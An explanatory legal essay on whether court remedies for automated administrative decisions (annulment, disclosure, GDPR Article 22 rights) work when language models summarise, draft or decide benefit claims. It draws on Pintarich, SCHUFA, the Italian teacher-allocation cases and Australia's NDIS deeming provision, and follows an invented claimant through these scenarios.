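# Court remedies for automated administrative decisions, and whether they work for language-model caseworkers

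## Automated decisions, judicial review and language models

An automated administrative decision is an official decision in which software determines the outcome of a person's case, such as a claim for a benefit or a school place, with no human judgement on that case. Public authorities have issued such decisions for decades. More often, an official signs a decision after relying on a computer-generated score, summary or draft, which is called an assisted decision. People who believe a decision about them is unlawful can go to court, and courts in Italy, the Netherlands, France and Australia have had to decide how far that right protects people when software did much of the work. Nearly all the software in those cases followed written rules. Large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, generate text in response to instructions and documents. They leave different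 evidence of how a decision was reached than rule-based software does, and that evidence determines what a court can usefully order.

### One claim, three systems

In an invented case, Ines, a warehouse worker who lives alone, applies for a housing supplement. The law grants it to single tenants whose income over the past three months averaged no more than €1,500 a month, counting only money earned in those months. Her payslips show €1,900, €1,450 and €1,180, an average of €1,510. In a covering letter, she explains that the €1,900 includes €300 of back pay for work she did the previous autumn. Without the back pay, her average is €1,410, so she qualifies.

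Suppose the authority has turned the conditions into code. The rule-based system adds up the payslips, divides by three, finds that the average of 1,510 is over the limit of 1,500, and refuses the claim. The online form has no field for the letter. Afterwards the authority has the input figures, the program version and the condition on which the claim failed. Anyone with these records can redo the calculation by hand and soon find the mistake. The programmers counted money by the date it was paid, but the law counts it by the date it was earned. The same version will always refuse this claim on the same figures, and it will also refuse any other claimant whose back pay lifts the average over the limit. The error therefore harms many claimants, but a court needs to find it only once.

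A statistical risk score could replace the code. To build one, analysts take several thousand old claims, mark those that later proved wrong, and use a program to find which characteristics best predicted them. The resulting model applies the weights from that training to Ines's irregular hours and recent change of address, and returns 0.71. The authority sends claims above 0.65 to an investigator and holds payment in the meantime. It can store the characteristics, the weights and the threshold, and a second run returns 0.71 again unless somebody has retrained the model. An inspector can work out how far the irregular hours raised the score, and can run many files through the model to test whether it treats some groups worse than others. But the weights don't supply a legal ground for refusing Ines, since the law has no condition about irregular hours.

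With a language model the authority writes a prompt, meaning the instructions and documents for one task. Here it holds the text of the law, the payslips, the letter and a request to assess the claim. The model generates its answer in small pieces called tokens, each a word or part of a word. At every step it computes a score z for each possible next token and converts the scores into probabilities:

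p(i) = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

The operator chooses T, the "temperature", and the program then draws a token at random according to those probabilities. If the text has reached "the claim is", the only continuations that matter might be "granted", with a score of 2.0, and "refused", with 1.6. At T = 1 the chance of "granted" is about 60 per cent, so roughly four in ten runs on an identical file would end in refusal. At T = 0.2 the chance of "granted" is 88 per cent, and as T approaches zero it comes out almost every time. This example is simplified, because a real model generates a page of analysis before it reaches that phrase, and the presence or absence of an early sentence about the back pay changes the probabilities of everything after it.

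Setting the temperature to zero does not quite guarantee the same text either. Tiny rounding differences, which can depend on how many other requests a server is handling, may change which word the model picks when two are almost equally likely, and the supplier may have replaced the model by the time of the hearing. An authority that holds its own copy of the model, controls the machines and fixes the random draw can get the same text twice, but it still won't know why the model produced it.

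Primerano (2026), in *The transition towards a model of administrative decision based on algorithms*, distinguishes deterministic algorithms, where a given input allows only one next step, from probabilistic ones, where it allows several. By that test the risk score is deterministic, like the code, because it computes a probability the same way each time. A language model in ordinary use is probabilistic. This matters for one of Primerano's premises, that an authority which adopts an algorithm exercises its discretion in advance and makes its later conduct more predictable. That seems right for code. A prompt is also written in advance, but an instruction to count only money earned in the period makes a correct calculation more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

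Of these systems, only the language model can use Ines's letter. It may take the back pay into account and get right what the code got wrong for everyone. It may also overlook the letter, or refuse her for exceeding a savings limit that does not exist. *Verantwoord vooruit* (2026), from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), attributes such errors to how the technology works: developers optimise these models primarily to generate realistic-looking output, and the models have no store of facts to check it against.

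A model does not usually retain anything about Ines after it produces its answer, so an inspector who later reviews her case relies on the authority's case log, the stored record of the prompt, input documents, model version, settings and output. With a full log, the inspector can check whether the letter reached the model, and can run the case fifty times with the letter and fifty times without it to find out how often the outcome changes. If the authority kept no log, the inspector has little more than the written refusal.

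### Summarising, drafting, deciding

An authority can give a language model more or less of the work on Ines's case. It can have the model condense a forty-page file into one page for an official to read before deciding, much as the British Home Office has tried with asylum interviews. If the page leaves out the letter, the official refuses in good faith, and nothing in the refusal shows that the letter existed.

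The model may instead draft the whole decision, including the outcome and reasons, for the official to sign, change or discard. Because the official then starts from a proposed answer, the obvious worry is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it sufficiently. However, a careful official with the draft and an open file may well save a claim that the draft wrongly rejects.

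Finally, the model can decide, so that its output goes to Ines and no official looks at her case. A "language-model caseworker" is a model in any of these roles.

Lawyers tend to distinguish automated decisions from assisted ones by whether an official signs them, because an official who uses a model to summarise or draft still answers for the result. This distinction is less obvious for the claimant, since a bad summary can determine the outcome as firmly as a machine decision would.

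### What the four administrations were using in 2025 and 2026

In the Vaste commissie voor Digitale Zaken's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2025), a set of written answers to a parliamentary committee, the Dutch state secretary for the interior reported that public bodies were using generative AI to support objection procedures and freedom-of-information requests. It could also support the assessment of applications. As far as the state secretary knew, nobody used it to take decisions, but the state secretary also acknowledged that officials' private use of consumer chatbots is hard to establish. In one listed pilot that comes close to casework, a system at WerkSaam, an employment service in West-Friesland, transcribes intake interviews with jobseekers, generates summaries, suggests questions and recommends suitable forms of support.

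*Overheidsbrede Monitor Generatieve AI* (Hoekstra, Bruijne and colleagues, December 2025), written for the research organisation TNO, found 81 generative AI applications in Dutch public bodies, 37 of them in daily use. A year earlier the number had been 8, according to NL Digital Government. Two of the applications summarise information, 18 look up and analyse it, and 11 handle contact with citizens. The classification has no category for drafting or taking decisions, but such uses may still exist. Another 24 applications are general assistants that officials can use for almost any task, the count excludes individual use by officials, and the researchers state that they cannot establish how representative their findings are.

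One of those assistants is Robin, which the Dutch justice ministry built as a protected alternative to public chatbots. Officials can upload documents and ask questions about them. According to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *AI-Radar 2026* (2026), two thirds of 21 bodies in justice and migration were experimenting with AI, mostly text tools, and two thirds had only one or two applications in operation.

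The benefits agency UWV, which decides on unemployment and disability claims, is closer to Ines's situation. Its staff policy of May 2025 gave summarising large amounts of complex text as an example of what generative AI could do for employees (UWV, 2025). A UWV quarterly overview also lists a pilot that transcribes and summarises speech to help insurance doctors record their work. Suppliers can change quickly. In *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer*, El Boujdaini and Neijenhuis (2026) asked ministers about a report that UWV would drop the French assistant Le Chat in mid-May 2026 and start a pilot with Microsoft's Copilot. An authority that switches supplier without having logged model versions will struggle to establish a year later what produced a given summary.

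The nearest Dutch example of drafting is a tool for handling objections, in which citizens ask an authority to reconsider its own decision. The Algorithm Register's entry *AiBezwaar*, last changed in April 2026, describes the tool as in use. It analyses incoming e-mails, identifies the grounds of objection and suggests a reply. According to another entry in the register, an official must assess that text and personally mark the objection as founded or unfounded before the case can close. Texts that officials have edited are suggested again in later cases. A language model could do all this, but so could a program that retrieves stock paragraphs, so AiBezwaar is only a probable case of drafting by a language model. The April entry lists the tool under "other algorithms", the register's residual category, and leaves the impact assessment field empty, although a ruling on an objection is itself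 a decision with legal effect.

France looks different, at least in *France*, a survey by the public lawyer Lanna (2026). Its examples are the calculation of family allowances, the allocation of university places through the Parcoursup platform, and the employment agency France Travail's use of AI to determine who receives unemployment benefit, how much and for how long. Lanna does not describe any of them as a language model, but the survey gives examples, not a full list. The French state's digital directorate has tested a language-model assistant called Albert with advisers at public service counters, though helping an adviser answer a question is still some way from drafting a decision.

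The two countries also differ in who builds their systems. Lanna reports that French authorities mostly design their algorithms themselves, with security and policing as the main exception. The Dutch researchers found that no authority can build a generative application entirely in-house, because the underlying models come from companies such as OpenAI, Mistral and Google. Forty-four of the 81 applications ran on American models, and for 34 the researchers could not trace the model's country of origin. A French court that wants to know how an allowance was calculated can often ask the ministry's own engineers, whereas if a Dutch court has questions about a language model, the authority may have to ask its supplier.

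Whether public administrations in Italy and Australia use language models on individual cases is undocumented, so their use can't be ruled out. An Italian statute of September 2025 allows public administrations to use AI to support their decisions and keeps a person solely responsible for the result, but it doesn't show whether they use it in practice. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency ran a trial of Microsoft's Copilot across dozens of agencies in the first half of 2024. The trial gave thousands of officials a summarising and drafting tool for general office work, but it doesn't show how individual case files were handled in the two years after.

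### What a court can do about a decision

In judicial review, a court examines whether a public authority acted lawfully. It does not decide the merits, meaning what it would have done in the authority's place. In Ines's case, the court can ask whether the authority counted income as the law requires, considered her letter and gave reasons. If the law had instead offered the supplement to "deserving cases" and left the authority to judge who qualified, the court would have far less scope to question whether Ines was deserving.

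When a challenge succeeds, the court usually sets the decision aside, which is called annulment or, in common-law countries, quashing. This seldom results in a payment. The case typically goes back to the authority, which must decide again without repeating the error and may lawfully refuse again on better grounds. A court may also be able to issue a declaration, which is a binding statement of the legal position, or award damages for loss, which usually requires more than proof that the decision was unlawful.

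Italy's regional administrative courts, and the Consiglio di Stato above them, can annul a decision and award damages. If the authority has no discretion left, they can order it to grant what the claimant asked for, and if it ignores a judgment, they can appoint a commissioner to act in its place. Many social security disputes go to the ordinary labour courts instead.

Dutch claimants must normally lodge an objection with the authority before they sue. An administrative court can then annul the decision, order a new one, substitute its own ruling, or annul the decision but leave its legal consequences in place, for example when the outcome was correct but poorly reasoned. It can also award damages within limits. Challenges to a general rule or a whole system, rather than a single decision, mostly go to the civil courts.

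The French administrative courts, headed by the Conseil d'État, can annul a decision, order the authority to act by a deadline or face a penalty, and award compensation. In some benefit disputes, they decide the claimant's entitlement themselves.

Australia's Federal Court and High Court can quash a federal decision, send it back, compel an official to perform a duty, forbid unlawful action and make declarations. Compensation requires a separate legal claim. The Administrative Review Tribunal, which is not a court, reconsiders decisions on their merits and can replace them with its own.

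The French Conseil constitutionnel reviews whether statutes comply with the constitution, either before they enter into force or when one of the two highest courts refers a question that arose in a lawsuit. It can strike a provision down or uphold it on condition that authorities read it in a particular way. It cannot annul Ines's refusal, but its ruling on the statute binds the court that can annul it.

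### Article 22

In the three European countries, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also gives people a right not to have decisions about them made solely by automated means, such as profiling, if those decisions have legal effects for them or affect them in a similarly significant way. Refusal of a housing supplement clearly meets this test. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if the person has given explicit consent, or if EU or national law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. Public authorities nearly always rely on the last exception. Where a decision rests on contract or consent, the person can at least demand human intervention, give their view and contest the result. Tighter limits apply to sensitive data such as health records.

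France used to prohibit fully automated decisions but has now used the power to authorise them. Lanna sets out three conditions that French law imposes: the authority must explain the processing fully, must not use sensitive data, and must control the algorithm well enough to explain in detail, in a form the person can understand, how the processing was done.

Much depends on the word "solely", because an authority whose model only summarised Ines's file or drafted the refusal will reply that an official took the decision. The GDPR does not apply to Australian authorities deciding Australian claims, so a claimant there has to argue from the statute governing the decision and from general administrative law.

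### Remedies and conditions of lawfulness

The French conditions are requirements that an authority must meet for its decisions to be lawful, not remedies. A remedy is what a court orders, or the law requires, once a decision has turned out to be unlawful, such as annulment, a fresh decision or repayment. In the Dutch answers to parliament, the state secretary was asked how to reduce errors by AI and called for the involvement of a person with the authority and competence to take the decision and to change it, which is a condition of lawfulness. Asked how to keep false output from harming citizens, the state secretary pointed, among other things, to the right to object, which is a route to a remedy.

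Writing on automated decisions often confuses remedies with conditions, and many of the best-known judicial "remedies" are really conditions. In the cases about the software that assigned Italian teachers to schools, the Consiglio di Stato set requirements for future use of algorithms, including that a human must be able to check and reject the result. Such a requirement does not itself give a claimant relief, as an annulment does, but she can use it to challenge the next decision. Because of what it reviews, the Conseil constitutionnel can set conditions for the use of software but cannot give an individual claimant a remedy. Disclosure can be a remedy, when a court orders an authority to give a document to one claimant, or a condition, when the law requires every authority to publish certain things before anyone complains.

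With a language model, conditions and remedies differ partly in timing. An authority can prepare for a condition by keeping case logs, giving an official real power over the file, or deciding that the model is unsuitable and not using it. A remedy comes after the model has run. If a court annuls Ines's refusal and sends the claim back, an official can decide it properly from the payslips and the letter, whatever the model did. But if the court orders the authority to show what went into the original refusal, and nobody kept the prompt, the authority cannot produce it.

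## Whether there is a decision, and who made it

A court can annul only what counts as a decision. Whether there was one is rarely in doubt when an official has signed a refusal, but it is open to question when software produced the letter and nobody read it before it was sent. The leading Australian case involved an ordinary letter template, years before authorities had language models. The tax office successfully argued that its own letter was not a decision.

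### The letter from the tax office

Joseph Pintarich filed his tax returns for 2010 to 2013 late. In November 2014 the Australian Taxation Office sent him a statement of account for A$1,156,787.72, made up of about $821,000 in tax and $335,000 in interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest, which it may do if, for example, special circumstances make a waiver fair. The request went to Ian Celantano, an official who had the power to grant it but wrongly believed that he could not waive more than $75,000.

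Pintarich and Celantano spoke by phone in early December. The Federal Court of Australia's trial judgment, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2017), reproduces both accounts. According to Celantano's note, he wanted the tax paid in full while the office considered the interest. Pintarich remembered Celantano telling him that if he could pay by February, "it will all be over and done with". He asked for that in writing so he could take it to his bank.

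Celantano then entered some details in a computer template. The system generated a letter and sent it from another location, and he never saw the text. In the letter, dated 8 December, the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January 2015 and described this "payout figure" as including an estimated amount of interest. The sum was about $17,000 more than the tax and about $318,000 less than the whole debt. Celantano could not explain in court how the sentence about interest got into the letter. Pintarich's bank lent him money relying on the letter, and he paid the agreed sum on the last day.

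The office kept considering the waiver. In May 2015 it refused nearly all of the request and demanded $344,604.90 within 14 days. In August it told Pintarich that the December letter had been "issued in error". After a further request, it waived part of the interest in May 2016. Pintarich challenged that decision in court, arguing that the office had already used its power to waive the interest in December 2014 and so could not decide the matter again on worse terms. The trial judge disagreed, and Pintarich appealed.

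### The majority's argument

The appeal judgment is the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018). Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, agreed with Pintarich that the letter naturally meant the lump sum would settle both the tax and the interest. He still lost, on the following argument.

1. The office can waive interest only by deciding to waive it. (Both sides accepted this.)
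2. Such a decision requires a mental process of reaching a conclusion, and an outward act that expresses the conclusion.
3. Celantano was the only official considering the request, and by 8 December he had reached no conclusion on it.
4. So the office had not decided to waive the interest, whatever the letter meant, and it remained free to decide in 2016.

Pintarich had not challenged the trial judge's findings about what Celantano was thinking, so the argument depends on the requirement of a mental process. That requirement has fairly weak support. The judges took it from *Semunigus*, a 1999 refugee case in which a tribunal member signed a decision and handed it to the registry, and new submissions arrived later that day. The court had to settle whether the decision was already final, and nobody doubted that the member had made up his mind.

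The majority, Moshinsky and Derrington, acknowledged this difference but saw no reason why the same description should not fit a tax waiver. They also considered a Western Australian case in which two organisations had applied to hold a polo tournament on the same beach on the same day. The court in that case held that by granting one application the council had refused the other, even if nobody had considered the refusal. The majority distinguished the case because it concerned the meaning of "decision" in a law on review. They accepted that their own description might not fit every issue. *Pintarich* therefore does not establish that a decision without human thought is impossible in Australian law.

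### The dissent, and the authority's way out

Justice Kerr would have allowed the appeal. He asked whether the letter arose from the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would understand it as a decision. Celantano was doing his job, had authority to deal with the request, and meant to send a letter. Kerr compared him to an official who dictates a letter, gets it back with the wrong contents and signs it without checking. That official has made a decision, though not the one he intended. Judges can also issue orders that do not express what they meant, and courts have a "slip rule" for correcting them.

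Under Kerr's view, an authority can still correct some typing errors. In some circumstances a decision that rests on a serious legal mistake has no legal force, and the authority may decide again. The tax office could have argued that its letter was such a decision, but it would have had to show what was legally wrong with the waiver. It chose instead to argue that it had made no decision, which required only evidence of what Celantano had been thinking.

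The main objection to the ruling is that an authority can avoid being bound by its own letter by pointing to its official's state of mind, which the recipient has no way of knowing. The majority conceded that the outcome might seem unfair and might make official letters less reliable. They replied that the situation was unusual, that this letter was ambiguous, and that an authority would normally have to produce evidence that a letter did not reflect a conclusion. This requirement offers some protection against an authority that merely regrets a generous letter, but almost none where letters routinely go out unread, because the authority can then truthfully say of any letter that nobody had reached a conclusion.

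Such cases may not be rare. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, points to the spread of automated systems across federal agencies and the likelihood of errors in their code and data. Woellner (2020), in *It is a bad look*, adds that limitations in the tax office's system had prevented Celantano from proofreading the final letter. If so, the error came more from the system's design than from one official's carelessness, and it could happen to other taxpayers.

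The office's one reasonable argument was that Pintarich should have been alerted by the three more statements it sent before he paid, which showed that interest was still accumulating. However, the letter made the settlement conditional on payment by 30 January, so on either reading of the letter the whole debt would have remained on his account until he paid.

At the appeal hearing, the judges raised two other possible grounds, contract and estoppel. Estoppel can stop someone from going back on a statement that another person has relied on to their detriment. All three judges refused to let Pintarich add these grounds, because the office would have run its case differently had he raised them at trial. Kerr thought them "not without potential merit". The High Court declined to hear a further appeal in October 2018, so it is not known whether they would have succeeded.

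### Statutes that treat the computer's output as the official's

Parliament can remove the need for a human conclusion by passing a deeming provision, which treats a computer's output as the decision of a named official. Huggins cites a count of 29 provisions in 2017 that authorised computers to make decisions. *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment* (Brennan, Sacher and Santow, 2026) gives a count of 46 for 2024, though the two counts may have used different methods. The Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts federal bills, now treats such provisions as necessary. Under its *Instructor Guidance Note* (2026), a system that makes administrative decisions under legislation needs express authority, and the law must nominate a natural person, usually a minister or agency head, as ultimately responsible.

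The most ambitious example concerns the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for people with disabilities. Parliament passed the amending act on 19 August 2026, according to NDIS (2026). The Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (2026) explains that the agency's chief executive can arrange in writing for a program to take certain kinds of action. Section 59B then treats the program's actions under that arrangement as the chief executive's own "for all purposes". These actions include exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgement and forming a "state of mind", which was missing in *Pintarich*.

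Before a program can do any of that, the chief executive must issue a procedure that lists circumstances and fixes the outcome for each. For instance, any circumstance on one list might always lead to a yes and any on another to a no, while anyone who fits neither list goes to a human. The department's example is approving a low-cost piece of equipment that is on a pre-approved list and fits the person's existing plan. The House of Representatives added a duty to publish details of certain arrangements at least seven days before they start (Department of Health, Disability and Ageing, *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill*, 2026). None of the later Senate amendments in the department's *Final changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations)* (2026) concerns automation.

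If a provision like section 59B had covered interest waivers in 2014, and the tax office had arranged for a program to grant them, the office could not have argued that nobody had reached a conclusion. But the office had made no such arrangement. Celantano was using the template to write a letter, and the department says a program generally needs no statutory authority if it only assists a decision-maker or sends a notice. The deeming provision may therefore not cover the most common uses of a language model, summarising and drafting. The chief executive could choose to include them, since the act's definition of administrative action covers parts of a decision and steps related to one. Even then, the person affected would gain no right to a merits review that the act does not already give.

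A language model that decides by weighing the whole file also fits the new act badly, because the act requires the procedure to fix the outcome in advance. An agency might still use a model to establish whether circumstance B is present, say by reading a therapist's report, and then apply the fixed rule. But the chief executive must be satisfied that the circumstance is objective enough for a computer program to discern, and it isn't clear how reliably a model would have to read such reports to meet that test.

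The act also lets the chief executive replace a program's action if satisfied that it was not "correct or preferable", with effect from as early as the day of the original action. The department presents this power as a safeguard for participants, for example where the program relied on incomplete data. But as the department describes it, the power is not limited to changes in the participant's favour. Someone in Pintarich's position could still lose what the computer had granted, although the authority would have to make a new decision openly, and a court could examine it.

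Brennan and colleagues object that participants cannot rely on this safeguard either. Only the chief executive can use the power, so ordinary staff cannot use it to correct a computer's mistake, and the chief executive does not have to consider a participant's request. They also fear that the arrangement will restrict internal review, because the scheme's existing law bars officials from reviewing their own decisions. Section 59B partly addresses this concern by expressly allowing the chief executive to review a decision that a computer made in the chief executive's name.

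### The unfinished federal reform

Australia still has no general law on automated decisions. In 2023 the royal commission on Robodebt, an unlawful scheme of automated welfare debts, asked the government to consider one, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government*. A public consultation ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2025). iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that in July 2026 the government gave the Attorney-General the task of developing a framework.

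In September, Kate Chaney, a member of parliament, sought to bring in safeguards sooner with her *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026). It would require human oversight of high-risk decisions, including the power to override the computer, and a right to fast review. According to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), the government is unlikely to support the bill because it is preparing its own safeguards, on which it was still consulting that month.

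A narrower change is set for 10 December 2026. From then, bodies subject to federal privacy law must disclose in their privacy policies when a program makes, or substantially shapes, decisions that significantly affect people, according to a legal briefing on Mondaq. "Substantially shapes" could well cover the summaries and drafts that deeming provisions leave out, but disclosure in a privacy policy does not create a decision that anyone can challenge.

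### A score that counted as the decision

The EU Court of Justice faced a related problem in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA described its method in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that only the bank had made a decision.

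In December 2023, in case C-634/21, the court read the word "decision" broadly and held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that a bank refuses a loan in almost all cases where a consumer's score is too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the court reasoned, the agency would owe the consumer no explanation, and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

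Courts therefore look for different evidence under *Pintarich* and SCHUFA. An Australian court that follows the *Pintarich* majority asks what the official concluded, and if the official concluded nothing, it may find that there was no decision. A court applying SCHUFA asks what determined the outcome, and it may find that a decision was made at an earlier stage, even if a person formally took the last step.

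SCHUFA is a limited precedent for public administration. It concerns data protection rights and does not settle when a Dutch or Italian court must annul an administrative act. It also involved two organisations, whereas an authority that runs its own model is answerable for both the output and the final decision, so the gap that worried the court is narrower. If the authority argues that an official made the decision, a claimant can reply that the official drew strongly on the model. It is uncertain how strongly the official must have drawn on it, because the court set no minimum.

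The difference could matter a great deal in a planned Australian system for assessing disability support. As Brennan and colleagues describe it, staff would interview the participant, and a tool called I-CAN would generate the funding and support plan. Staff could ask for a new assessment with different inputs but could not amend the plan. The department's consultation papers treat the assessment as "an input into the decision to approve a plan", and participants could not challenge it separately. The review tribunal could order another assessment but could not change the plan. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, there would be a strong case that the assessment is itself the decision.

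### An unread letter, a summary and an edited draft

Suppose a language model drafts a letter about Ines's housing supplement, and the system sends it without any official reading it. Ines is entitled to the supplement once the authority disregards her back pay. If the letter grants the supplement and the authority later withdraws it, the *Pintarich* majority's test favours the authority, because no official had reached a conclusion. By then Ines may have signed a lease she can't afford without the money, and she would have to try estoppel or seek compensation.

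If the letter refuses her claim, the same test means there is no refusal for a court to quash. But her claim is still undecided, so she can ask the court to order the authority to decide it. That may be as useful as having a refusal quashed, which would also usually lead to a fresh decision. To ask for this order, however, she has to know that nobody read the letter. On Kerr's approach she would not need to know, because the letter would count as a decision anyway. She could ask the court to quash a refusal, or rely on a grant until the authority had lawfully set it aside.

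A deeming provision would lead to much the same result as Kerr's approach, but only if the authority had formally arranged for the model to decide. An authority has made no such arrangement if it told its officials to read every draft and they did not. Under EU law the unread refusal is the easy case. Ines does not need to rely on SCHUFA, because no human took part and the letter determines whether she gets the money. She can therefore argue that the authority had no legal basis for deciding this way, or that the law provided too few safeguards. She can also ask the national court to annul the refusal simply because her income was miscalculated.

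Now suppose that the model summarises Ines's file but leaves out her letter about the back pay, and an official refuses the claim after reading only the summary. The official reached a conclusion and expressed it, which meets both parts of the majority's test, so Ines can challenge the refusal, though not the summary itself. In Australia she would have a good argument from *Peko-Wallsend* (1986), in which a minister relied on a departmental summary that omitted a material fact. The High Court held that a minister may use a summary, but that the decision is unlawful if the summary leaves out something important that the law requires the minister to consider. There is no evident reason for the rule to differ when a model writes the summary.

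SCHUFA might allow Ines to challenge the summary as well. If the summary ends with "income above the limit, not eligible" and officials nearly always follow such a line, it works much like a credit score. A summary that only restates the documents is harder to call a decision, even if an omission in it settled her case, because it doesn't point towards an outcome. The omission is probably the better argument for Ines, because she needs to show only that the official never saw her letter, not how often officials follow the model.

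An official who edits a draft before sending it has clearly decided something, but perhaps not everything in the letter. Celantano had likewise decided to give Pintarich time to pay. The majority treated the interest as a separate matter that needed its own conclusion, while Kerr thought it artificial to accept one part of the letter as a decision and disregard another. Suppose the model's draft grants Ines the supplement and, without being asked, also waives an old overpayment of €600. The official corrects the start date, doesn't notice the waiver and sends the letter. On the majority's reasoning, the grant stands, but the authority could still demand the €600.

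If the edited draft refuses her claim, Ines can challenge the refusal as the official's own decision under either Australian approach. For Article 22, the substance of the edits matters more than their number. An official who rewrites half the sentences but never questions the outcome may have drawn on the draft as strongly as the bank drew on SCHUFA's score. That is not true of an official who recalculates Ines's income and then changes a single word. Ines does not have to prove which happened to get the refusal annulled, because the income calculation is wrong whoever made it.

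## Disclosure of rules, code and data

Whether a program or an official refused Ines's claim, she can prove that the authority miscalculated her income only if she finds out how it did the sum. The authority could give her four things. The first is notice that it used software on her claim, without which she may not think to ask for the rest. The second is the rules in plain language, such as "we add up the last three months' payslips and divide by three". She could use that rule to calculate €1,510 herself, but she might miss the mistake, because the person who wrote the rule may have missed it too. The third is the source code, the program as its developers wrote it, which would show an expert that the program counts back pay in the month it arrives. The fourth is the data and assumptions, which here are the three payslip figures and the developers' belief that people earn money in the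 month they receive it.

Courts in Italy, the Netherlands and France have each required a different mix of these.

### The Italian teachers

In 2015 a new law authorised Italy's education ministry to hire teachers permanently through an extraordinary national procedure, and the ministry used a program to allocate the posts. Under the law, the program had to go through each teacher's preferred provinces in order and, within each province, through the types of post in the teacher's order of preference. A group of experienced upper-secondary teachers on the Bari list were assigned to lower-secondary schools in provinces far from home, to teach subjects they had never taught. A few weeks later, in the next phase of the procedure, colleagues who ranked below them got the posts they had asked for in their home province, and nobody could tell the higher-ranked teachers why. The following year the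 ministry used a program to transfer teachers between provinces, which led to similar complaints.

Gilda, a teachers' union, asked to see the algorithm behind the 2016 transfers. In September 2016 the ministry handed over a memorandum by HPE Services, the company that had built the software. It summarised the rules on transfers and described how the program prepared the input data, assigned areas and schools, and published the results. The ministry refused to release the source code, arguing that copyright protected it and that it was not an "administrative document", the category that the Italian law on access covers.

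TAR Lazio (2017), the regional administrative court in Rome, rejected both arguments. The program alone determined where each teacher went, so the court treated it as an administrative act in electronic form. The court found it irrelevant that a private company had written the code, or that few teachers could read it, since a teacher could hire someone who could. It also reasoned that copyright protects an author's right to profit from a work, and that a union copying code to defend its members takes none of that profit.

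The court accepted that the memorandum made the program's operation understandable to an ordinary citizen, but still found it insufficient. A description is one party's account of its program, and only someone with the code can look for programming errors. However, Gilda could use the code only to protect its members, and it relied on a right of access reserved for people with a direct interest in a document. Italy's general freedom-of-information right has an exception for intellectual property, so a journalist without a direct interest might have been refused the code. The same court later extended access to the software that had managed the written tests in a competition for head teachers (*Sì al diritto di accesso all'algoritmo di calcolo del software*, La Nuova Procedura Civile, 2019).

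Gilda received incomplete code and gave it to four engineers, whose findings Molise Tabloid published in a statement from the union. One phase of the transfers ran on COBOL, a programming language from around 1960, and the others on C. Lines of code were missing, as were the database structure, files the code referred to, and any record of how the input data had been prepared. The engineers could not establish whether the company or the ministry had run the program on the teachers' data. They concluded that these gaps made a full check impossible. Gilda had commissioned the report and had reason to criticise the ministry, but the report's list of missing items is specific and shows why source code is of limited use without the data and assumptions.

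### A rule that people can know

*Cons. Stato Sez. VI, 08-04-2019, n. 2270* (2019), the judgment of Italy's highest administrative court, the Consiglio di Stato, in the Bari teachers' case, sets out the principle that Italian lawyers now call knowability (*conoscibilità*). The court approved of automation in general and said authorities should use it for large numbers of standardised claims. But it reasoned that an algorithm's technical rule is still a general administrative rule, which people write and the machine only applies, so people must be able to know it like any other rule. This covers who wrote the algorithm, how they developed it, how it decides, what priorities it assigns and which data it treats as relevant. The authority must also explain the "technical formula" in terms of the legal rule behind it, so that citizens and judges can read it.

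TAR Lazio had given the union raw material to examine for itself, whereas the Consiglio di Stato required the authority to explain the algorithm. Fasano's *Le decisioni automatizzate nella pubblica amministrazione* argues from the court's wording that explanations must accompany the algorithm from the planning stage onwards, not only on request. This reading is plausible but demanding, because an authority would need to understand its program before using it.

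The Consiglio di Stato's *Sentenza 13 dicembre 2019, n. 8472* (2019) decided a case about the 2016 transfers. The ministry argued that the algorithm was simply its directives in mathematical form. The court replied that an authority can't assume that a program matches the law but has to prove it in technical terms, at least by showing what instructions people gave and how the operations worked. In both cases the court held that it was impossible to understand how the program had allocated the posts, and that this alone made the procedure unlawful.

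The December judgment added a duty of notice taken from the GDPR, under which everyone has the right to know that an automated process concerns them and to receive meaningful information about its logic. It also required that the authority itself, not only the citizen, be able to know the algorithm. It dismissed software companies' interest in confidentiality on the ground that companies that supply tools for the exercise of public power accept the transparency that comes with it.

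*Algoritmico, troppo algoritmico* (Laviola, 2020) traces the knowability principle to Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which obliges authorities to give reasons and gives people access to their own file. But Article 41 also makes that access subject to legitimate interests in confidentiality. The court did not discuss this limit, so its reasoning may be incomplete, and suppliers' lawyers were bound to raise confidentiality again.

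### When the supplier may refuse

Italy's 2023 procurement code wrote the case law into statute for public contracts. Under Article 30, an authority that buys or develops automated tools must ensure that the source code, its documentation and anything else needed to understand the tools' logic are available. The Consiglio di Stato interpreted the article in judgment 4857 of 2025, which *I sistemi di intelligenza artificiale nella giurisprudenza amministrativa* (Benelli, 2025) quotes at length. The court read the article generously for decisions that an algorithm makes, holding that the statement of reasons must refer to the code and the mathematical model and that the people affected can also obtain the data set.

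However, the court held that Article 30 does not apply to tools that merely support a human decision. For such tools, an authority may license proprietary software and leave the rights with the supplier, who can then refuse to show the code to third parties. The court worried that disclosure could destroy the software's commercial value without helping the requester defend a claim.

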